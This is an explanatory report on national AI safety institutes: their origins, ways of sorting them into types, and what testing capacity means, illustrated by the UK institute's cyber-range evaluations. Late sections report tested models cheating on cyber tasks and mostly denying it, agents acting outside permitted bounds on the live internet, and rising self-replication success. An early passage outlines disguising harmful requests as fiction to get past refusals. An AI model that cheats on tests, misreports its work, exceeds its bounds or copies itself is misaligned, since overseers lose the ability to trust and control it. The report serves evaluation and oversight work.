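# Types of national AI safety institute and whether their capacity can be compared

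## What is an AI safety institute, and why compare them?

An AI safety institute is a technical body that a government runs or mandates to deal with the risks of advanced AI, whatever its official name. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and more than ten governments now have one. Some institutes test AI models with their own staff, while others mainly write standards, pay for research or coordinate agencies that already existed. Politicians, officials and researchers usually compare institutes by staff, budget or number of tests, but whether such comparisons make sense depends on what each institute is for.

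### Evaluations

Testing is the activity most closely tied to the institutes. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) describes a very simple one, in which the government loads a widely available model such as Meta's LLaMA onto its own computers, sends it prompts and checks whether it could help someone do harm.

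Suppose the harm is computer crime. The testers might give the model fifty small programs, each with a known flaw, and count how many it breaks into, which measures what the model can do. They might then measure its behaviour by asking it outright for help with an attack and noting how often it refuses. To test the safeguards, they would disguise the same request, perhaps as a scene in a novel, and count how many tries it takes to get past the refusals. At every step the testers have to choose how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and what counts as success, so two competent teams can get different results from the same model.

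Testers also need the company's cooperation to test a model that is not yet public. Clark imagined a government that would accept a release only if its own experts could first test the model for a particular misuse. The experts would send prompts through an API, an interface that lets outsiders use a model without holding a copy.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, names four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and abilities such as deception or self-copying that might put a system beyond human control. The paper argues that a state body should do this work because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and because tests that touch on national security need secret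 knowledge that only governments have. Under the paper's plan, the institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

Writers often compare AI safety testing to car crash tests. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, does this, as does *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The US road-safety agency crashes cars and rates them on a five-star scale that any buyer can read. The comparison helps explain why a government might test a private company's product, but it doesn't extend to the rating scale. CSIS noted in 2024 that experts had not agreed on what "frontier" model or "secure" system meant, or on the steps for testing one.

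### How the institutes arose

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the safety institute model to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. (Foundation models are large AI systems trained on massive data sets and suited to many uses.) The government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gives at least as much attention to national capability, economic growth and the use of AI in public services as to safety, and it earmarks the money for infrastructure and public procurement.

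The group's emphasis changed within months, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister announced that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute, according to the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute launched on 2 November, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its task as testing the safety of emerging types of AI.

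The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. This report calls it the US centre because its name has changed twice. Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. The European Union's AI Office also dates from early 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own institutes.

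At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they set out an ambition to build an international network and praised public bodies that do "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The "and/or" meant that, from the start, a body could count as part of the movement without testing any models. The signatories also spoke of making their methods complementary rather than identical.

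The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement lists ten founding members (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024): Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was included although it had not signed the Seoul statement, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not founding members. The members chose to work together on research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

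Membership of the International Network is a poor guide to what kind of body a country has at home. The network's mission statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and a month before the meeting CSIS reported that Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would set up an institute. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator, as the UK government (2025) announced. The ten members stayed the same, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. The network has since begun to set out common methods in writing, and its *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide to the automated evaluation of language models.

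### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find that all three were technical bodies inside government, had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and had no power to regulate.

Each trait had advantages. Being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to unreleased models, since a company that refused could expect stricter rules later, and may have given them sensitive information that private testers never see. The narrow mandate kept them small and let them fill their posts with specialists, including, in the UK and US, some of the best-known researchers in the field. Without regulatory power, they avoided much of the procedure and political dispute that come with it. The lack of that power also means that an institute can find a fault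 in a model but cannot make anyone fix it.

Other bodies differ from this pattern. The EU AI Office regulates the European Union's whole AI market and has a safety unit. France combined safety with an interest in innovation. Singapore's institute is based in a university, and South Korea's in a government-funded electronics research institute, so neither is a government office as the British one is.

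The first three institutes also differed from one another. By autumn 2024, only the UK had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The US centre had detailed plans and some evidence that it had begun carrying them out. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to adopt evaluations designed by others. The three traits therefore describe an institute's place in the state and what it may not do, but not the work its staff do from day to day.

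### Who compares institutes, and for what

Comparisons are useful to governments that want to set up their own institute. Araujo and colleagues wrote partly for them, because they thought the variety of models might confuse a newcomer. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an Africa-wide institute that would test locally developed models, study regional risks and develop policy. It notes that some existing institutes belong to government departments while others are independent. Anyone planning an institute would want to know what each arrangement costs and delivers, and the existing institutes are the only evidence.

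Legislatures ask the narrower question of how much money to give. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives took up a bill to establish the US centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought that was too little and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Another country's spending is a useful guide only to the extent that its institute does the same work. The Associated Press report put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which supports a larger American budget only if their work is similar enough to compare.

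Members of the International Network have to divide work among themselves. CSIS advised them to do this according to each member's comparative advantage in expertise, capacity and funding, with more responsibility for mature institutes such as those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It also proposed eventually giving members influence in proportion to what they contribute, and suggested that newcomers might first have to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity. These proposals require different measurements. Members need to know which institute is good at which task to assign projects, what minimum to require of newcomers, and something close to a total of each member's contributions to allocate influence.

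The most demanding use of a comparison would be in an international agreement. Several writers take the Paris climate agreement of 2015 as a model. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains that each state sets its own target and is supposed to strengthen it over time, which probably drew in more countries than a jointly negotiated, binding target would have. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* adds that the model depends on mutual pressure, regular updates and reliable measurement. Under a similar agreement for the institutes, each state would pledge a level of testing capacity and the others would review whether it had reached that level.

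Testing capacity is hard to measure because it has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same in every country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would rely on the institutes' own judgements of risk. A weak measure of capacity would do even more damage under that treaty, because a state would have to trust the findings of foreign institutes whose competence it could not easily check.

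### Capacity, indicators and comparability

Capacity is what an institute can do with its people, money, equipment, access to models and legal authority. These depend on one another. For example, to test a new model well, an institute needs both staff who can write the tests and a developer who will let them use the model.

Nobody can measure capacity directly, so people use capacity indicators, which are figures they treat as signs of it. An input indicator records resources, such as staff or budget. An output indicator counts what an institute produces, such as reports or completed tests. An outcome indicator records a change that resulted from the work, such as a developer repairing a safeguard because a test broke it. From inputs to outputs to outcomes, indicators get closer to what people want to know but harder to find. Anyone using an outcome indicator must also show that the change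 would not have happened anyway, for example that the developer would not have repaired the safeguard without the test.

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses all three kinds of measure to assess how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Earmarked funding for a national institute is an input, a published government report on AI risk is an output, and the use of a country's safety benchmark by foreign institutions is close to an outcome.

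Figures for different institutes are comparable if they measure the same thing in each one. Even accurate figures may not be comparable. For example, a staff of thirty may be engineers who test models by attacking them, or officials who draft guidance and organise meetings. Treating the two staffs as equal testing capacity would be a mistake.

Whether a country has an institute is itself a figure of this sort, a one or a zero. The World Internet Conference counts it as one of seven yes-or-no items under a heading on coordination and regulation. A country with an institute and nothing else under that heading falls in the second-lowest of five tiers. Having an institute is not a condition for the next two tiers, but it is one of the conditions for the highest. What the institute does makes no difference to this item. Testing and research count under other headings, mostly as the work of the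 country's institutions in general. The writing group sensibly warns against reading the results as a ranking.

In 2024, CSIS reviewed the institutes' public statements and found that most members of the International Network planned to focus on the same seven functions, from technical research to promoting safety guidelines abroad. But most of the institutes were only months old, and the survey covered their plans, so it does not show that they were alike in practice.

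Two institutes can share a name and have almost no work in common. Britain and Japan each had an AI Safety Institute for a year, until the UK renamed its institute in February 2025. The British institute tests leading AI systems before their public release. Japan had asked its institute to conduct surveys and study evaluation methods and standards, and had ruled out research and development. Counting the models each institute tested would have made the Japanese one look inactive, when its government had given it other work.

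## How can the institutes be sorted into types?

Researchers have sorted the institutes by when governments founded them, what functions they perform and how far along they are in being set up. Most of these schemes date from 2024, when the institutes had produced little work, and were not meant for comparing staff or budgets. For that comparison, it makes more sense to sort institutes by whether they mainly test models, write standards, fund research or coordinate other bodies.

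### Existing classifications

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes partly by date, comparing other bodies with a first wave of British, American and Japanese institutes. They considered Canada's and Singapore's institutes potentially similar to these and the EU AI Office distinct, and thought France's evaluation centre might belong to a new trend. They also thought a second wave might combine safety with innovation and appeal more to developing countries. But an institute's founding date is a poor guide to its work. Germany decided to found its institute only in June 2026, yet it drew on the British example, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*).

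Araujo and colleagues also list three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations are part of all three rather than a separate function, since testing a model is a form of research, the tests can become standards, and institutes can share the results. The drawback is that an institute that tests models and one that writes guidance on testing can both appear under "evaluations". The paper's overview table lists evaluations as an activity of both the British and Japanese institutes, although Araujo and colleagues expected Japan to rely on other countries' tests.

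*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, classifies institutes by four roles: R&D, standard-setting, international coordination and regulation. It also separates institutes that governments built from scratch, as in the UK and US, from those that grew out of existing bodies, as in Singapore. The survey lists the same roles for the British and American institutes, but Araujo and colleagues found that Britain left standard-setting to a separate AI Standards Hub. The only role it lists for Japan's institute is R&D, which the institute had said it would not do. The Centre apparently counted studying evaluation methods and possible standards as R&D.

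These two schemes are not independent. The Centre based its roles on a forthcoming paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Araujo and colleagues' work the following month. Araujo and colleagues took most of the facts in their overview table from the Centre. Agreement between the two schemes is therefore weak evidence that the categories are right.

Participants in an expert workshop came closer to sorting institutes by their work. They suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties, roles that one institute could combine (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*). In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) propose evaluation, foundational research (including sponsoring other people's projects) and information exchange. In *Who Should Run Advanced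 AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ask the narrower question of whether governments should evaluate models themselves, support private evaluators or do both.

Later schemes cover more countries. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, maps eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China. It records governance structure, objectives and functions separately, so a university institute and a ministry office can be listed under the same function. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan, 2025) sorts by stage, separating operating institutes, announced institutes, and members of the International Network that have no institute. This is a useful first filter, but it doesn't describe what the institutes do. The World Internet Conference scores whole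 countries on six dimensions and 22 indicators and does not sort institutes.

### Four types

An in-house evaluator is an institute whose own staff design and run tests on models. The UK institute is the clearest example. Its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

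A standards and measurement body mainly produces guidance, test methods or standards, as Japan's institute does. A research-funding programme mainly pays for or hosts research at universities and laboratories, as Singapore's university-based institute does. The Singapore institute received a S$50 million setup grant in 2022, before it took on the role of a safety institute.

A coordination network consists of existing agencies or research centres with a small secretariat. France's institute, INESIA, brings together several public bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and the national metrology laboratory LNE.

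Three of these types correspond to the workshop's roles, and the research-funding programme comes from Variengien and Martinet's point about sponsorship. International cooperation is not a type because every member of the International Network does it.

The types can overlap, because testing, standards and research are kinds of work, whereas a coordination network is a way of organising work. A network's member agencies might test models, as the British institute does. The network type is still worth keeping, because anyone comparing a network's staff with the British institute's would first have to decide whom to count. The network's secretariat could have five employees while its member agencies have hundreds of relevant specialists.

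### Why regulatory power is a separate dimension

The EU AI Office is responsible for evaluating general-purpose models and drawing up codes of practice, and it can also require information from developers and impose penalties. Its inspection and fining powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to veda.ng, a personal website that divides the institutes' work into measuring, standardising and enforcing. If the office were put in a separate fifth type for regulators, nobody would compare its testing with Britain's, even though the two bodies might run similar tests.

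Regulatory power affects how a body gets access to a model and whether it can act on test results, but not the test itself. Variengien and Martinet note that the AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports growing calls for regulation in Britain. If Parliament gave the UK institute binding powers, it would have a stronger claim to access, but its staff could keep running the same tests, so it would still be the same type of institute.

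The Centre for Future Generations argues that the AI Office is not a safety institute, partly because enforcement might make it harder to win developers' trust. It also points to slow recruitment. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office had no head of its safety unit or chief scientist, while the UK institute had published its first progress report within 81 days. But the Office had a much wider remit and had grown out of an existing structure, so the delay is poor evidence about the effect of regulatory power alone.

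An institute can have a secure basis in law but no binding power over companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes this point about Japan, whose 2025 AI Promotion Act authorises national planning and research support.

### Exclusive boxes and ideal types

In *Putting Typologies to Work* (2012), the political scientists David Collier, Jody LaPorte and Jason Seawright treat a typology as a form of measurement that deserves the same care as a numerical scale. Its author should state the overall concept and the dimensions that separate the types. By the usual standard, the types should also be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that each institute belongs to exactly one.

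Institutes can instead be compared with ideal types, an idea associated with the sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model that real cases resemble to varying degrees. The UK institute is close to the pure evaluator, but it has also run a grant programme and released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. Ideal types let us describe it as mainly an evaluator that does some of the work of a research funder and a measurement body, whereas assigning it to a single category would leave out that other work.

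Exclusive categories make the institutes easy to count, but ideal types describe them better. Ideal types also make a bad fit easier to explain away, because any institute that doesn't match one type can be called a mixture. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a sorting rule before looking at the cases, assigning each institute to its nearest type under that rule, and recording any substantial second type beside it.

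Giovanni Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, warned against stretching a concept to cover cases that lack its defining features. Dropping some of those features lets the concept properly cover more cases, but it then conveys less information about each case. The term "AI safety institute" has been broadened in this way. Including the AI Office alongside the first-wave institutes means dropping the condition that the body cannot regulate, and including Singapore's university centre means accepting a government mandate in place of a government office.

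"Evaluation" can stretch in the same way unless one keeps the word for actual tests.

### Three sorting rules

The first possible rule is to assign each institute to the type that best matches its founding mandate. This works as soon as a government announces the institute, and the evidence is usually public. But mandates are often broad, and they describe plans the institute may never carry out.

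The second rule classifies an institute by the activity that takes the largest share of its staff or spending. This rule comes closest to describing what an institute does, but few institutes publish the necessary breakdown, and staff and spending can give different results. Suppose an institute has 40 employees, 30 of whom test models, and spends £12 million of its £20 million budget on university grants. It would be classified as an evaluator by staff but as a research-funding programme by spending.

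Published output is the third option. Outsiders can check it, but they cannot see confidential tests, and they have to decide how much weight to give a blog post relative to a technical standard.

The table applies all three rules to the national institutes and to the EU AI Office. Entries for staff or spending are mostly based on descriptions of the work, because detailed accounts are rare. The table sorts the EU AI Office by its work on codes of practice and leaves out regulation.

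| Institute | By founding mandate | By staff or spending | By published output | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | No |
| US centre | Standards body | Evaluator | Standards body in 2024; no current research | No |
| Japan | Standards body | Unknown | Standards body, with some testing | No |
| EU AI Office | Standards body, with evaluation | Unknown | Standards body | Yes |
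| South Korea | Evaluator, with research | Unknown | Some joint testing | No |
| Singapore | Research-funding programme | Research-funding programme | Standards body, with some testing | No |
| Canada | Evaluator | Research-funding programme | Standards body, with some testing | No |
| France | Coordination network | Coordination network | Standards body, with some testing | No |
| Australia | Evaluator (provisional) | Too early | Too early | No |
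| Germany (outside the Network) | Evaluator | Coordination network | Too early | No |
| India (outside the Network) | Standards body (provisional) | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| China's AI Safety and Development Association (outside the Network) | Coordination network | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Published output makes some institutes look more alike than they are. In 2026, in short guides responding to questions from the International Network, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about setting priorities with limited resources, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Judged by these guides, all three are near the standards type, but Singapore's institute hosts research, France's coordinates agencies, and Canada's puts much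 of its money into outside research.

India's entry is provisional for another reason. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* reports that a minister announced an institute in January 2025 and that its first budget might be 200 million rupees. Yet *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that national guidelines issued in November 2025 still proposed one.

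China has several candidates for a national institute. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network and could not tell whether its listed projects were its own or work its members would have done anyway. The table uses the China AI Safety and Development Association, a grouping of Chinese institutions launched in 2025, because it acts as China's counterpart to institutes abroad. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose staff helped write the World Internet Conference's report, has no clear national mandate.

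Some cases do not belong in the table. Kenya is a member of the International Network but had no formal institute in Kore and Dhawan's survey. Brazil had announced one with an environmental focus. New York has a centre that is supposed to test advanced AI systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*), but it belongs to a state government. It could still count towards a measure of total public testing capacity in the United States.

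### Institutes that change type

Japan's institute is a standards body on most readings of its mandate. But it has also described itself as a hub that gathers information from industry and academia and encourages them to work together, which sounds more like a coordination network. It has published, among other work, a comparison of Japanese business guidelines with the American framework for managing AI risk.

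Japan also helped lead an international test of whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Classifying Japan's institute as an evaluator on this basis would give too much weight to one shared exercise, since the institute's mandate and most of its published work concern methods and guidance.

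The US centre has changed more clearly. Its original goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other institutions. Variengien and Martinet expected it to coordinate many organisations in developing testing standards. Its name still mentions standards. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

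In 2024 the centre's published work also fitted the standards type, because it had drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of foundation models but had not published an overview of its own evaluations. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the centre's job was to assess new AI models and that it had stopped publishing its research. Its current work makes it an evaluator, but a classification based on published output would either keep it in the standards type or suggest that it does almost nothing.

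Anyone measuring an institute's output also has to decide whether to count the work of its host body. The centre's host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the AI Risk Management Framework before the centre existed and planned model evaluations under a separate programme. Including this work would make the centre look more productive than it was, but leaving it out would hide expertise that the centre may be able to use. Either choice is defensible for a particular purpose, but a comparison of several institutes has to treat all their host bodies the same way.

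Germany's institute is an evaluator if classified by its mandate but a coordination network if classified by its staff. The government wants it to evaluate advanced models scientifically, with no regulatory role. For now, though, it is a "virtual" institute that uses existing capacity at two agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for networks such as telecommunications and energy.

Both agencies are regulators, although the institute will not regulate. Interest groups want it clearly separated from regulation so that developers will cooperate with it. Pralle and colleagues discuss turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government, which would have more freedom to set pay. If that company hired its own testers, Germany's institute would count as an evaluator by its staffing as well.

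For comparisons of capacity, it is best to classify each institute by the work that takes the largest share of its staff or spending, because people most often compare staff and money. Where no breakdown has been published, the institute's mandate is a reasonable substitute, provided the substitution is noted in the entry. Published output works better as a check on the other two. When the methods give different results, as they do for the United States, the difference should be recorded.

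### Australia as a test case

Australia's minister for industry announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026, according to hey.paris, a personal website. Australia was already a founding member of the International Network, although the site says it would join through the new institute. Australian officials had attended the network's 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

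The Australian government wants its institute to monitor and test emerging AI and to share information about its risks. This mandate provisionally makes the institute an evaluator, though a coordination network could equally do the monitoring and information sharing. Staff and spending cannot yet confirm the classification, because the institute opened in early 2026 and Australia's financial year runs from July to June, so its first full year will not end until June 2027.

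Earlier Australian work doesn't show which type the institute will be either. Australia contributed to the multilingual test that Japan helped to lead, drawing on researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency. That work began before the institute existed, so it should not count as the institute's output. The institute will be an in-house evaluator if it hires people to design and run tests. It will be a coordination network if Data61 and other public bodies keep doing the testing while a small office organises them, even if the published results carry the institute's name.

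## What makes up the capacity of an institute that tests models itself?

An institute that tests models itself needs specialist staff, computing power, secure places to run tests, access to models, and the trust of developers and government. The UK institute, which publishes as AISI, is the best one to study because it has published a lot about its tests. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). AISI's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 researchers in the spring of 2024.

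A recent example of these people's work is a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. The institute published the results on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every run they completed, with no human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

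### Getting access to the model

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale. Testing open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, doesn't even require the developer's cooperation. AISI has tested two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open-weight models would therefore learn about new cyber capabilities months after they appeared in closed models.

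Zero Energy required much closer cooperation. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, over four days from 10 November 2026, the institute tested an unreleased version of the model that lacked its usual safeguards against cyber misuse. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused to attack the network, in which case the testers would not have learned whether it could. For a closed model, an institute normally has to get such a version from the developer. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the London defence think tank RUSI expects this dependence to grow, because outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find security problems as models become more sophisticated.

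The institute cannot compel developers to give it access and relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, these turned out to depend on the US government as well. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

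The first reports of the request appeared around 25 September. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. By these dates, the interruption lasted a little over two weeks, though it may have been longer for Anthropic's models. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

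Nothing suggests that the institute lost staff, money or computers during those weeks, but it could no longer count on seeing two leading developers' newest models before release. A comparison based on staff or budget would not have shown this. The Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place a month after the reversal and might not have happened without it.

A legal right of access, like the one the EU AI Office has, would help an institute deal with a reluctant developer, but would help less if a foreign government opposed the access. If British law required an American company to give access and the American government asked it to refuse, the company might delay releasing its model in Britain.

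### Choosing the threat and building the test

Before building anything, the testers have to decide which danger to study and what evidence would show that a model poses it. This takes people who know how the harm happens in practice. Without that expertise, an institute is likely to test whatever is easiest to score. For some threats, such as biological weapons, the testers may also need security clearance and facilities for handling secret information.

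For Zero Energy, the institute chose the threat of an intruder breaking into a well-defended company. The range simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research section. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the model is told this goal but not how to reach it.

The range took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Some of the necessary expertise therefore came from people who are not counted in the institute's staff figures. An institute with equally good engineers but no such partners would probably have built a less realistic network or taken longer.

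The institute's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. Zero Energy has none, which makes it more like a real network but also makes failures harder to interpret. When a model fails on a range with a planted weakness, the testers know that it missed something. On their own, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could have meant either that the model was not capable enough or that the network had no way in. The success of the two newer models ruled out the second explanation.

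Good tests also soon become too easy. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges, and by November models were solving the hardest of them at the first attempt. In a post that Constantin quotes, Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

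Once the best models solve a range every time, evaluators can still use it to compare the models' speed and cost, but not to find the limits of their abilities. An evaluator's capacity therefore depends less on how many tests it has than on how quickly its staff can build new ones. If an institute lost the staff who build its tests, it might look as capable as before for a few months because it would still have the old tests.

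### Running the test

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took around 15 hours or more, so the institute could not have fitted them all into four days one after another. It must have run several copies of the network at once. At the median price, model usage for the 12 runs would have cost about $2,000, which is very little next to the cost of five months of specialists' work.

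Computing power can also change the result. Evaluators usually cap how much of it an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) may use on a task. The AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears, which tasks it can solve and even how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. An institute that had enough computing power for only short runs might have stopped GPT-6 Astra after a day and recorded mostly failures, and its accurate report of those runs would have misled readers about what the model can do.

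Capacity also includes the ability to run tests safely. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents the institute was testing in July 2026 acted outside their permitted bounds on the live internet. An institute that tests capable agents needs strong barriers around its tests and a way to monitor them as they run, or it may cause the kind of harm it is supposed to study.

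The institute's computers also need protection, because they may hold methods of attack and test results for unreleased models. Engineers at the AI Security Institute have used advanced AI models to search their research platform for faulty settings, according to a case study the institute published in July 2026.

### Judging the result

Success on Zero Energy was easy to define, because a model either gained control of the research section or did not. Most of the difficulty was in working out what success meant.

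The institute found that a setup error had given the models a better starting position than intended, which let them skip an early part of the attack. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have completed the whole attack. If all three models benefited from the same error, though, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is still informative.

Zorz also notes that the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. It was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. The result may therefore overstate what the models could do to a typical company. But the institute thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance.

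Models also sometimes pass tests without doing the task as intended. In July 2026 the institute reported on five leading models that it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). An evaluator therefore cannot rely on the final score or on the model's own account. Someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise a shortcut has to read the record of what the model did, which can run to many thousands of lines. Otherwise the institute may credit the model with a skill it doesn't have.

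### Telling the developer and the government

When testers find a weakness in a safeguard, they need to tell the developer before the public, so that the developer can repair it before criminals learn about it. Developers have to trust the institute to keep both the weakness and their unreleased products secret. They give the institute access voluntarily and could withdraw it after a leak.

The institute also needs a way to reach officials who can act on its findings. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It can also write directly to the head of government, as it did in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which is dated 29 November 2026 and was published by the prime minister's office the next day.

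Zero Energy shows why these connections matter. The institute cannot secure British companies' networks, but the NCSC advises companies on how to do so. In response to the institute's findings, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The same findings from an institute with no connection to a cyber agency might have reached only AI researchers.

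### Publishing

Publication lets outsiders check the institute's methods and helps the public judge its work. Testers must decide how much to disclose, because a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report on Zero Energy, states in its abstract the purpose of the test and that safeguards were absent. Without these details, readers might have concluded that anyone with an OpenAI account could break into a well-defended company.

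The institute's broadest publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, brings together two years of tests. The success rate on its self-replication tests, which cover skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute could measure this trend only because it had kept testing successive models, which a new institute could not have done however many people it hired. These rates come from controlled tests and do not mean that 60% of attempts to escape from a real company would succeed.

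The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. This suggests that its testers are skilled, but it is not much use for tracking progress, because a safeguard that fails after ten minutes and one that holds for a week both count as vulnerable. The time and expertise needed to defeat a safeguard are more informative than the number of systems found vulnerable.

Some of the institute's publications are meant for other evaluators. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in how advanced models are evaluated, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Its testing software may be the most widely useful thing it has released.

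### Inspect

Inspect is a free, open-source program for writing and running evaluations. The institute released it in spring 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a scoring rule. To test whether a model can break into fifty flawed programs, for example, the testers would load the programs as tasks, set the model's tools and number of attempts, and have Inspect check whether each break-in worked. Inspect then runs the tasks and keeps a log.

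Other evaluators can use the same software to test a different model or repeat a test to check a result, without writing the basic code themselves. Sharing software also makes results easier to compare, because two institutes can use identical tasks, limits and scoring rules. They could still get different results if one tested a newer version of the model or a version without safeguards.

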